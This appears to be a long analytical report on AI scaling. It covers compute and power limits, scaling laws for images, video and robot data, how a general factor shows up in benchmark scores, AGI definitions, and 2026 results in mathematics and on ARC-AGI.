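Power is the tightest limit. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP uses about 5,000 times the compute used to train Meta's largest Llama 3 model. Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to reduce the power needed by a factor of 4, less precise arithmetic by a factor of 2, and longer training by a factor of 3. The run would then need about 200 times the power used to train the Llama model, or 6 gigawatts. In late 2025, Epoch AI expected five data-centre campuses to pass one gigawatt during 2026. One of these campuses would need to grow about sixfold in four years to power the run alone, or a developer could spread the run over several sites. The data limit is looser than it would be for text alone because it includes other kinds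 of data.

If training compute grew fourfold a year from GPT-4's level, it would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2029. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and growing from 10²⁶ to 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the same rate would take about five and a half years. Anthropic's recent progress has therefore not depended on training at the largest feasible scale, and the company can still use more compute if other sources of improvement slow down.

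Money may limit the growth of compute before electric power does. If computation per dollar improves by a third each year, increasing compute fourfold a year requires spending to triple each year, an 81-fold increase over four years. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold early in 2026. Growth sped up largely because Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, became a bigger part of the total. By the third quarter, Anthropic's growth had slowed to about 47 percent a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year. That is still enough to pay for the trend, but revenue can't grow this fast for long.

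The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on whether methods also improve more slowly. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year, methods become three times as efficient each year, and horizons double every 3.6 months. Suppose too that each doubling of effective compute multiplies horizons by the same factor. If compute growth falls to twofold a year and methods keep improving as before, the doubling time rises to 5 months. If the yearly efficiency gain from methods also falls, from threefold to about 1.7-fold, the doubling time rises to 7.2 months, close to the original trend. Over three years, horizons would grow about 1,000-fold at the current pace, 150-fold if only compute growth slows, and 32-fold if both slow.

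Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. But Davidson considers it plausible that a shortage of compute for experiments will matter later, especially if the most valuable new methods work only in larger training runs.

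## Do images, sound, video and robot data add to general capability?

Training on images, sound, video or robot data gives a model abilities with those data, but so far it has added little to what the same model can do with text. There is strong evidence that models of each kind of data, or modality, improve predictably with scale. Results are mixed on whether training one model on several modalities improves its performance on each, and most of the effects on language are small. The boldest claim is that combining modalities produces abilities that text alone would not, and the best evidence for it comes from spatial reasoning and robot control. Developers also have a practical reason to use other data, since good text may run short.

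### Scaling laws for images, video and sound

Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, trained transformers on photographs, video, captioned images and computer-generated mathematics problems. In every case the part of the loss above a floor fell as a power law in training compute, as it does for text:

| Data | Floor | Exponent | Cut in avoidable loss from ten times the compute |
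|---|---|---|---|
| Images of 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | 35% |
| Images of 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | 31% |
| Images of 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | 21% |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | 28% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | 32% |

The loss floors are not comparable across kinds of data, because a token means something different in each. The exponents show that sharper images are harder to learn. According to the fitted formulas for model size, a model with a billion parameters has a total avoidable loss of only about 4 on an 8 × 8 image, so it predicts them almost perfectly. On a 32 × 32 image, still only thumbnail-sized, the figure is about 356.

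A model can still have useful things to learn when its loss is close to its floor. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to name the object in a picture, performance kept improving with model size, even at sizes where the loss on predicting images had almost stopped falling. In mathematics, however, larger models did better on problems harder than those in training only to the extent that they also did better on problems like those in training.

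They also found that the best model size grew roughly as C^0.7 in every domain. This exponent is close to Kaplan and colleagues' estimate for language, which later work lowered to about 0.5. The two teams overlapped and used similar methods, so the agreement between domains may partly reflect a shared error.

Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, fitted the Chinchilla formula to seven kinds of data, using models with 8 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Ten times the parameters or data shrinks the formula's size term or data term by these amounts:

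| Data | Cut in the size term | Cut in the data term |
|---|---|---|
| Computer code | 57% | 52% |
| Molecules, written as text | 57% | 45% |
| Speech | 51% | 42% |
| Text | 34% | 40% |
| Images | 26% | 26% |
| Images with captions | 24% | 22% |

The order in this table is more informative than the exact figures, because a different dataset and fit can change the exponents behind them a lot. For text, those exponents are 0.18 and 0.22, compared with 0.35 and 0.37 in the corrected Chinchilla formula. Every modality studied so far improves along a regular curve, but a laboratory has to measure each curve separately.

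### How images and sound become tokens

A transformer works on a sequence of tokens, so developers have to convert other data into a similar sequence. One way is to represent images and sound as codes from fixed lists. Aghajanyan and colleagues used one network to compress each image into a grid of 1,024 codes, each chosen from a list of 8,192, and another to turn speech into 50 codes a second from a list of 2,000. The main model then predicted the next code the same way it predicted the next piece of text.

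The other common method doesn't use a vocabulary. A program cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 small squares, and the model converts the pixels of each square into a list of numbers the same length as the one for a text token. The model can then read images, but it can't generate them by choosing each square from a list. Many developers therefore measure the loss only on the text that accompanies the images. Others also train the model to generate images by diffusion, in which they add random noise to a picture and the model learns to remove it. A "vision loss" can therefore measure either how well a model describes pictures or how well it makes them, and the two may scale differently.

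### Joining modalities early or late

Researchers use the terms "early fusion" and "late fusion" in two senses. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses them to describe the network's design. An early-fusion model feeds text and squares cut from images into the same transformer from the first layer. A late-fusion model passes images through a separate vision network before combining the result with the text.

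Shukor and colleagues compared early fusion and late fusion across 457 models with 300 million to 4 billion parameters. For both designs, the loss fell with training compute C as C^(−0.049), almost the same exponent as for GPT-3 on text. Early fusion was slightly better in small models, and the gap closed as the models grew. Late fusion also needed more parameters for a given compute budget, so its extra components brought no advantage. The study trained every model from scratch, so it does not rule out a benefit from reusing an already trained vision network, which can save a developer a lot of compute.

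In the other sense, the terms describe when developers add images to training. Developers have usually trained a language model on text and added images later, though some now mix them in from the first step. In *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion*, Liew, Suzuki and Tokui (2026) fixed the total amount of text and captioned images at 56 billion tokens and varied only the timing. Adding images later gave a lower loss on captions but a higher loss on text.

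The advantage of late joining on captions shrank from 0.159 for a model with 300 million parameters to 0.095 for one with a billion. This is close to the fitted rule, in which the advantage is inversely proportional to the square root of model size. Late joining did not consistently improve results on tests that ask questions about pictures, even where its caption loss was lower. Liew and colleagues therefore recommend early joining for large models.

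The recommendation seems sensible, but the most extreme late schedule makes late joining look worse than it would be in practice. That schedule included no plain text after the switch to captions, and the smaller model's text loss rose from 3.41 to 6.31. With a milder schedule that kept 22 percent text after the switch, the loss rose only to 3.53.

### When do modalities compete?

A model that learns two modalities may gain from what they have in common, but it must also divide its parameters and training between them. Aghajanyan and colleagues put both effects into one formula. If half of the training tokens come from each modality, the average loss is

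L(both) = ½ × [L(first) + L(second)] − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

L(first) and L(second) are the losses of two separate models of the same size, each trained on one of the halves. S is the most that the modalities can gain from each other. The last two terms are the loss added by competition, which falls as the number of parameters N and the total number of tokens D grow. The constants A, B, α and β differ for each pair of modalities.

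Suppose the gain S lowers loss by 0.10. If competition raises a small model's loss by 0.25, its average loss is 0.15 higher than that of two separate models. If competition raises a large model's loss by only 0.04, its average loss is 0.06 lower than that of two separate models. Aghajanyan and colleagues use the term "competition barrier" for the point where the two effects are equal.

For speech and text, they predicted that crossing the barrier with the least compute would take a model with 28.35 billion parameters trained on 45.12 billion tokens. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it did better than separate speech and text models of the same size. This is impressive because no model in the fit had more than 6.7 billion parameters. But they tested only one of the seven pairs they fitted in this way.

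Competition between modalities also affected the course of training. The loss on one modality could stop improving for long stretches while the other improved. In one run with 2.7 billion parameters, progress on speech paused for about 15,000 steps. The average loss still fell smoothly, so the pauses were visible only in the separate losses for each modality. Larger models had fewer pauses, presumably because they had enough capacity to learn both modalities at once.

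*Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several earlier studies added plain text to a set of captioned images, which changed both the proportions and the total amount of data. Their results therefore can't isolate the effect of pairing images with text.

### Does image data help or harm language?

Controlled experiments suggest that adding images and video to training changes language performance little. In *Beyond Language Modeling*, Tong, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained one model on 520 billion text tokens and others on the same amount of text plus about 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding video without captions left prediction of web text unchanged or slightly better, while adding captioned images made it slightly worse. Tong and colleagues attribute the decline to the captions, whose wording differs from that of ordinary web pages. On a second collection of text,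 less like the training data, every model trained on a mixture did somewhat worse than the text-only model.

Han, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining*, found that text data helps vision more than image data helps language. When they held the image data at 50 billion tokens and added as many as 200 billion tokens of text, scores rose on every group of image-understanding tests, and image generation improved too. When they held the text fixed and added captioned images, language scores fell slightly. Training the model to generate images had no clear effect on language.

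Han and colleagues also varied how hard the images were. Learning to produce plain coloured backgrounds alongside text lowered text perplexity by 0.211, while learning real photographs raised it by 0.075 and video by 0.052. They conclude that simple tasks help the other modality and complex ones compete with it, but the effects are too small to establish this. Similar models in Tong and colleagues' study had a perplexity of around 15, and at that level the largest of these changes is about 0.014 in loss. That is less than the usual variation between random seeds, and Han and colleagues used a single seed.

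Liew and colleagues measured how much training on plain text helps a model predict image captions, and how much training on captions helps it predict text. A text token was worth only 0.013 of a caption token for predicting captions, while a caption token was worth 0.44 of a text token for predicting text. Web pages that mix pictures with prose transferred much better in both directions. Han and colleagues found a large benefit from text, but they measured how well models answer questions about pictures. Answering those questions takes language skill as well as sight, so text can improve the answers even if it barely helps the model predict captions.

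Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, trained models on 250 billion text tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with text. Average scores on 16 text benchmarks stayed about level. The researchers estimated that, with the largest addition, reaching a given text loss took about 17 percent more total compute than training on text alone. The added tokens increased compute by 30 percent, so by this estimate they helped somewhat with language, but less than the same amount of plain text would have.

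In a later experiment, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*, separated the effect of images from that of the text that came with them. They trained pairs of models on identical text in identical order, but for one model in each pair they replaced every image with blank padding. The two models' loss on plain text never differed by more than about 0.13 percent. The small benefit to language in the earlier study therefore probably came from the accompanying text, and the images themselves neither helped nor harmed language performance.

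The images helped the model predict the text beside them, and this benefit grew from about 3 percent of the loss to 8 percent as compute increased about 24-fold, so a larger model can evidently make better use of images.

### GPT-4 with and without vision

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 gives exam results for the model and for a version without vision.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-4 without vision |
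|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 298 | 298 |
| LSAT, for law schools (out of 180) | 163 | 161 |
| SAT reading and writing (out of 800) | 710 | 710 |
| SAT mathematics (out of 800) | 700 | 690 |
| GRE quantitative (out of 170) | 163 | 157 |
| GRE verbal (out of 170) | 169 | 165 |
| AMC 10 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 30 | 36 |
| AMC 12 mathematics contest (out of 150) | 60 | 48 |

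Vision made little difference to most of these scores. Where it did help, the reason may be that some questions include a diagram that only one version could process. The score rose with vision on one contest and fell on the other, but each correct answer is worth 6 points, so the gaps are about one question on one contest and two on the other. Diagrams are a less likely explanation for the four-point gain on the verbal test, but one exam is weak evidence that vision improved the model's use of language. OpenAI did not publish how it trained either version, so the comparison is less controlled than the 2026 experiments.

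### Does vision need more data than language?

Whether vision needs more data than language seems to depend on whether the model has to generate images or only read them. Tong and colleagues found that, for an ordinary dense model, the best amount of language data grew with compute (C) as C^0.53 and the best amount of image data as C^0.63. If a model with a billion parameters needs equal amounts of both, one with 100 billion needs 14 times as much image data as language data, and one with a trillion needs about 51 times as much.

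| Study and model | What the vision loss measures | Data exponent, text | Data exponent, vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Generating images | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | Generating images | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Shukor and colleagues, early fusion | Predicting captions | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture of experts | Predicting text that accompanies images | about 0.35 | 0.38 |

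The large gap appears only when the model must generate images. This makes sense because a picture contains far more detail than its caption, and a model can describe the picture well without using most of that detail. The gap halved when Tong and colleagues used a mixture-of-experts design. They did not set how the model's capacity would be divided, and more experts came to specialize in language than in vision during training.

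Only comparisons within a row are safe. The text exponents alone range from 0.35 to 0.59, a larger difference than any between text and vision. Part of this spread may come from how researchers count parameters. Pearce and Song found that leaving out the embedding parameters, as Wu and colleagues did, can make data seem to matter less in small models.

### Spatial skills in a model that sees only text

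The blank-image experiment also provides some of the cleanest evidence that training on images can improve a model's performance on tasks without images. Wu and colleagues tested both versions of each model on 15 sets of spatial problems written entirely in text, such as following a route or working out where objects are. At the largest size, which used 3 billion parameters for each token, the model trained with real images scored 44.25 percent, compared with 39.87 percent for the one trained with blank images.

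Increasing model size raised the score much more than adding images did. Without any images, the score rose by nearly 25 points from the smallest model to the largest, while images added 4.4 points at the largest size. The gain from images also varied irregularly with size, from 3.6 points for a model with 128 million parameters to about 1.2 points for two larger ones, with no gain at one of the six sizes.

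The gains were steadiest on problems that require tracking an arrangement as it changes. In one task, the model had to list the moves that would rearrange a set of blocks into a tower. On the longest plans, with 5 to 12 blocks, the model trained with images solved 64 of 385 problems, compared with 50 for the model trained with blanks. Gains were less consistent on puzzles about geometry and physical common sense, perhaps because a model can learn their rules from text. Wu and colleagues did not repeat the training with other random seeds, so a difference of 14 problems is weak evidence on its own. Their earlier study found a similar advantage on text-only mazes and maps, but it compared models with and without the extra data, so the accompanying text could have contributed to the advantage.

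Han and colleagues tested transfer more directly with computer-drawn scenes of simple objects. They removed one concept, such as yellow objects, from the examples that taught a model to draw, but kept it in those that taught the model to answer questions about pictures. The model could not draw yellow objects, but knowledge of sizes, numbers and positions at least partly carried over to drawing. Very little transferred immediately from drawing to answering questions. But a model that had been trained to draw a colour or shape learned to answer questions about it much faster than a model that had never been trained on it. Joint training therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can use in one task what it learned in another, even when both involve the same picture.

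### Predicting what happens next

A world model predicts how its surroundings will change in response to an action. Tong and colleagues tested whether general training produces one. They gave a model four frames from a robot's camera and a movement written as ordinary text, and trained it to generate the next view. To plan a route, a program used the model to predict the results of many sequences of moves and kept those whose final predicted view was closest to a picture of the goal.

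Tong and colleagues found that a model trained on 50 billion tokens of robot navigation and 50 billion of ordinary video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation alone. Captioned images and even plain text also helped more than additional navigation data. In a separate test with a fixed total of 200 billion tokens, performance stopped improving once navigation made up about 1 percent of the data. They saw the same pattern when they trained models to answer questions about pictures. Broad data can therefore replace a good deal of specialised data, which is useful because robot recordings are scarce. The model also responded to typed requests such as "get out of the shadow!", but they show only selected examples of this.

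In a broader 2025 test, *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave Veo 3 tasks it had not been specifically trained to do. Veo 3 generates video from a picture and a written request. It could often trace the edges of objects, separate an object from its background, or complete a symmetrical pattern. Given ten attempts at each small maze, it drew a valid path at least once for 78 percent of them, compared with 14 percent for Veo 2, released less than a year earlier.

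The improvement between versions suggests that such abilities grow as video models get better, much as language models began to do tasks that nobody had trained them for. But specialised programs were still better at some of these tasks, and allowing ten attempts makes a system that is often wrong look more reliable than it is. A language model also rewrites requests before they reach Veo 3, so it could have solved part of a problem. The researchers checked this for several tasks, including the mazes, and found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve them from the picture alone. Veo 3 learned from captioned video, so its results don't show what a model could learn from video alone.

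### From Gato to robots that learn from people

*A Generalist Agent* (Reed et al., 2022) describes DeepMind's Gato, an early attempt to handle text, images and robot control with one model. The transformer, with about 1.2 billion parameters, played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers turned text, images, button presses and joint movements into one sequence of tokens and trained the model to imitate recorded examples, most of which came from specialised AI systems. Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of 604 control tasks.

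Gato showed that a model can perform many tasks with one set of parameters, but it gave much weaker evidence that learning one task helps with others. When the researchers adapted it to four new tasks, earlier training helped on some but not on an Atari boxing game, which looked very different from the earlier training data. Larger versions did better, though the largest was small even by 2022 standards.

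Robot developers have since looked for their own scaling laws. Generalist AI reported in November 2025 that it had trained a model, GEN-0, on 270,000 hours of robots and people handling objects. According to the company, the error in predicting the robot's next action fell as a power law in the amount of training data. Models with a billion parameters stopped benefiting from more data, while those with 7 billion or more continued to improve. In 2026, *RoboJEPA* fitted a similar curve to models that predict a robot's camera view.

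Predicting movements with less error may not help a robot finish more tasks, because one bad grip can make a long task fail even if the other predictions were good. Generalist AI also chose what to publish about its own product, and outsiders do not have the data to repeat the fit.

Physical Intelligence, another robotics company, tested transfer by removing parts of the training data. For its model π0.5, released in 2025, about 98 percent of the examples in the first stage of training came from sources other than the household robots it was meant to control, including other kinds of robots and captioned images from the web. After training, the model could control a robot to clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. Without the web data, it did worse mainly when the robot had to find unfamiliar kinds of objects, a task that captioned images would be expected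 to help with.

In a later study, researchers at the company and their academic partners added videos of people doing tasks that the robot had never practised. The videos hardly helped models with little earlier robot training, but they nearly doubled performance on those tasks for models trained on many robots and settings. The better-trained models also represented human and robot movements more similarly. If larger studies confirm this, the supply of useful robot data could grow greatly, because video of people is far easier to collect than recordings of robots.

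In all of this work, general data helped robots. None of the robot studies tested whether robot data makes a model better at language, mathematics or other tasks that don't involve moving things.

### Do different models come to see the same world?

One theory predicts that such benefits will become common as models grow. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues propose that models trained on different data are converging on the same internal picture of the world, because their data come from that world. If so, learning from one modality should improve a model's grasp of the others.

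Huh and colleagues tested this with pictures and their captions. For each picture, they found which other pictures were most similar in a vision model's representations. They then checked whether the captions of those same pictures were most similar in a language model's representations. The overlap was greater for better language models, but it reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 means complete agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also accept that some information exists in only one modality, which would make full convergence impossible.

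*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that larger networks can get higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained. Different models may therefore represent a cat as closer to a dog than to a lorry without sharing the same overall structure.

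Han and colleagues found that text improves image generation, even when the model draws without a written request, and they see this as support for the hypothesis. But they also found that meaningless text made of repeated letters improved image generation more than real web pages did. If this result holds up in repeated runs, at least part of the benefit comes from something other than a shared picture of the world, such as extra practice at handling sequences. Colours also failed to transfer between seeing and drawing, even though both tasks used the same objects within a single model, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis.

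## Does scale lead to general capability?

Scale has made AI models good at a wider range of tasks than many sceptics expected, but some of their abilities came only when developers added reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning. Larger pretraining runs had barely helped with those abilities. The best models also remain uneven. In November 2026 a Claude model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, while other leading models still miscounted objects in pictures.

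### The scaling hypothesis

In the well-known essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Sutton's examples include chess, Go and speech recognition. Sutton's explanation is that the available compute hardly changes during a single project, so adding expert knowledge is the quickest way to improve results, but some years later compute is far cheaper and the methods that can use more of it win.

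In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, the writer Gwern Branwen went further and proposed that intelligence is just simple neural units and learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. Small models trained on little data learn superficial patterns or memorise. Those shortcuts stop working when the problems are hard and varied enough, and a large model then has to learn something closer to the real structure. Practice on many tasks also gives it good starting assumptions about new ones, so it needs fewer examples. A later essay, *scaling hypothesis revisited*, says that the scaling curves had still not bent.

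Dario Amodei traces his belief in scale to speech recognition work at Baidu in 2014, where models kept improving as he made them larger and gave them more data. In interviews he has described a 2017 document he called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It held that clever techniques matter little compared with a few ingredients, including compute, plenty of varied data, long training, and an objective that keeps working as everything else grows. Amodei counts next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as such objectives.

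The strong form of the scaling hypothesis is that present methods would reach general intelligence with enough parameters, data and compute. A weaker form is that scale is necessary but new methods are needed too, or that scale makes new methods work. Reasoning models fit the weaker form well, since reinforcement learning works better when the base model is better. Amodei's version falls in between because it allows a new objective as long as the objective scales. That makes his version hard to test, because if every successful method that uses a lot of compute counts as scaling, no result could count against it.

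### What would count as general?

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides human ability into ten domains, following the theory behind most modern IQ tests, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

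Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. An AI that scored 90 percent on speed and zero on memory storage would still earn nine points out of a hundred from those two domains, though a system that can't retain anything new may not deserve to be called generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) addresses this by replacing the ordinary average with

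score = (average of s^p)^(1/p)

where s is the score in each domain. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and lower values of p give the weak domains more influence. GPT-5's score falls from 57 percent at p = 1 to 49 percent at p = 0.5, and reaches zero as p approaches zero, because one domain is at zero. How general GPT-5 was therefore depends on how far strengths may make up for weaknesses, which no measurement can settle.

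*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that fixing the domains in advance stops a developer from later narrowing the test to whatever its system does well. But covering many domains is different from coping with unfamiliar conditions, which the foundation ARC Prize emphasizes. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model that knows a great deal but learns slowly could do well by the ten-domain definition and badly by this one.

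### Does one factor explain most scores?

Models that are better at one thing are also better at most others, as we would expect if scale produces general capability. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of dozens of public models on standard benchmarks. The best single weighted combination of those scores captured about 80 percent of the variation between models, and the best three together captured about 97 percent. Within each family of models, the single best combination rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

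Epoch AI found a similar general factor in the data behind its capabilities index. It also found a weaker factor that it nicknamed "Claudiness", because Anthropic's models scored highest on it. Those models were unusually good at working as agents and unusually weak at vision and mathematics, relative to their overall level. Developers' choices therefore affect a model's strengths and weaknesses in ways that the general factor doesn't capture.

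The general factor may partly result from those choices. Suppose two skills are unrelated, but developers collect more data for each, raising both scores by 10 points a year, and each score also varies at random by about 5 points from model to model. Across five yearly models, the two skills would have a correlation of about 0.89, and one factor would explain 94 percent of the variation. Among models released in the same year, the correlation would be zero. A common factor in published scores could therefore come from a shared ability or from a company working on everything at once.

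A better test is to train a model on one subject and examine it on another. In *To Code, or Not To Code?* (2024), Aryabumi, Su and colleagues at Cohere found that adding code to the pretraining data raised scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2 percent, and on general knowledge by up to 4.2 percent. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Huan, Li and colleagues found that in most open models that had become good at mathematics, the gain had not carried over to other subjects. They then trained one model on mathematics alone, using two methods. It generalised well to other subjects when trained with RL, but often lost general ability when trained to imitate worked solutions. Even with RL, the effect on other subjects differed between the two models that Cheng and colleagues trained. Training on one subject can therefore improve results on others,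 but too irregularly to explain a common factor as strong as the one in published scores.

### The mathematical results of 2026

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, and it consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, two programs confirmed that it proved the standard statement, and several independent checkers accepted every step. Two of those checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

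It was one of many results. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that, on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also published 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt.

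These results rule out the view that language models only recombine memorised text in ways that sound like reasoning. They are weaker evidence of generality, because mathematics is one of the subjects that suit RL best, since its results can be checked. The Riemann proof also took months of expert guidance. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem and then directed Claude toward a setting where two ideas looked likely to combine. Alpöge says Claude supplied an important idea near the end of the proof. OpenAI's single-prompt results show more independence, but most of the problems are less famous.

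The proof also came without an explanation that people can follow. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the Lean code and began a readable guide with help from several AI models. The guide's second draft, described in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen statements that it doesn't prove outright.

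### Mistakes on easy questions

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, arranged in 136 groups of four close variants. The best five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. The paper also calculated how often a model would answer all four variants in a group correctly four times each, and the same five averaged 85.8 percent.

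Sixteen correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that was right 97 percent of the time, with its errors scattered at random, would meet it in only 61 percent of groups. The best models did much better because their errors were concentrated in a few questions that they repeatedly got wrong. People did not face the same standard. Individuals answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, and if their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about a fifth of the time. The sample is also biased against models, because every question had been answered incorrectly by at least one of the models the researchers used to write the questions, although nearly all the models tested were newer than those.

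In an earlier, larger set of questions, people did best on vision and worst on mathematics and rule-following, while models did best on mathematics and rule-following (98 percent) and worst on vision (83 percent). About 73 percent of the models' wrong answers came from misperceiving an image, most often by miscounting or misjudging a position or direction. Longer reasoning hardly helped with vision. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematics and rule-following but only 3 on vision.

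Other tests gave similar results. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), 16 percent of the 2,876 visual questions, and 62 percent of those about counting, were never answered correctly by any of the eight models. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), 53 percent of 8,573 failures came from perception, 41 percent from failing to infer something that the picture did not show directly, and only 5 percent from abstract reasoning. On the tasks in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), such as counting the separate regions in a drawing, GPT-5.5 scored 10.6 percent and people scored 96.1 percent. The exam had only 85 questions, but the gap is far too large to be chance. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5.5.

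Weak vision is a serious exception to general capability, though it may be temporary. GPT-6.2 Astra was consistent on 90 percent of the vision groups in Humanity's First Exam, up from 74 percent for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then at Google, released the first ARC test in 2019 to measure how well a system can learn something new. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one grid into the other and apply it to a new grid. Chollet estimates that scaling up base models about 50,000 times raised the score only from zero to about 10 percent. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 percent, and 87.5 percent with much more computation per puzzle. New methods clearly succeeded here where larger pretraining runs had failed, although o3 also needed a strong base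 model.

ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of grid puzzles, followed in 2025. The winning score in that year's contest was 24.03 percent. In 2026 four teams passed 85 percent, and the winner reached 91.25 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open model with 176 billion parameters wrote and tested programs to transform the grids, and another agent revised their answers. Frieder attributes the score to many complementary choices about design, training and inference rather than to any one component.

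Much smaller systems can also make progress on these puzzles. A model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public leaderboard. GPT-3, which has more than 2,000 times as many parameters, scored zero on the easier first version of the test. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that searches for short rules and solved 13.33 percent of a public set for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. A moderate ARC score is poor evidence of general capability because a narrow system can earn it.

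ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, discover the goal and plan a way to reach it. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game:

| Model | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

In the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that these two features tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics but did badly on these simple games.

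Constantin's *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (2026) shows that a benchmark score measures a whole system, so an improvement from one year to the next may come as much from better software around the model as from scale. The title overstates this result, because the features described let a model remember its own thinking but don't supply the rules of a game.

Efficiency matters as much as success under ARC Prize's own definition. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. The action count excludes the model's enormous prior training. People also bring a lifetime of experience to the test, but that experience includes far less text. ARC Prize is preparing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

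### Learning after deployment

People keep getting better at a job for years, but a deployed language model usually keeps the same parameters until its developer releases a new version. Anything it learns from its work has to go into its context or into stored notes. Frieder's ARC-AGI-3 agents rely on such notes. They try short sequences of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that outlast the model's limited context, without changing its parameters.

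Reynolds considers large contexts and external retrieval a way to fake persistent memory, which seems too dismissive given that the notes let an agent master an unfamiliar game. But mastering a game in a nine-hour contest is different from learning a profession, where much of the skill is hard to write down. Developers can also train the next model on records of the last one's work, so successive models slowly learn from experience. No published result shows that either method matches what a person learns from years in one job.

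### How the sceptics' predictions turned out

Several critics made claims specific enough to check:

| Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Main source of any change |
|---|---|---|
| nostalgebraist, 2021: larger language models won't be smart in any way that GPT-3 is not | Wrong | Larger base models, RL and longer reasoning |
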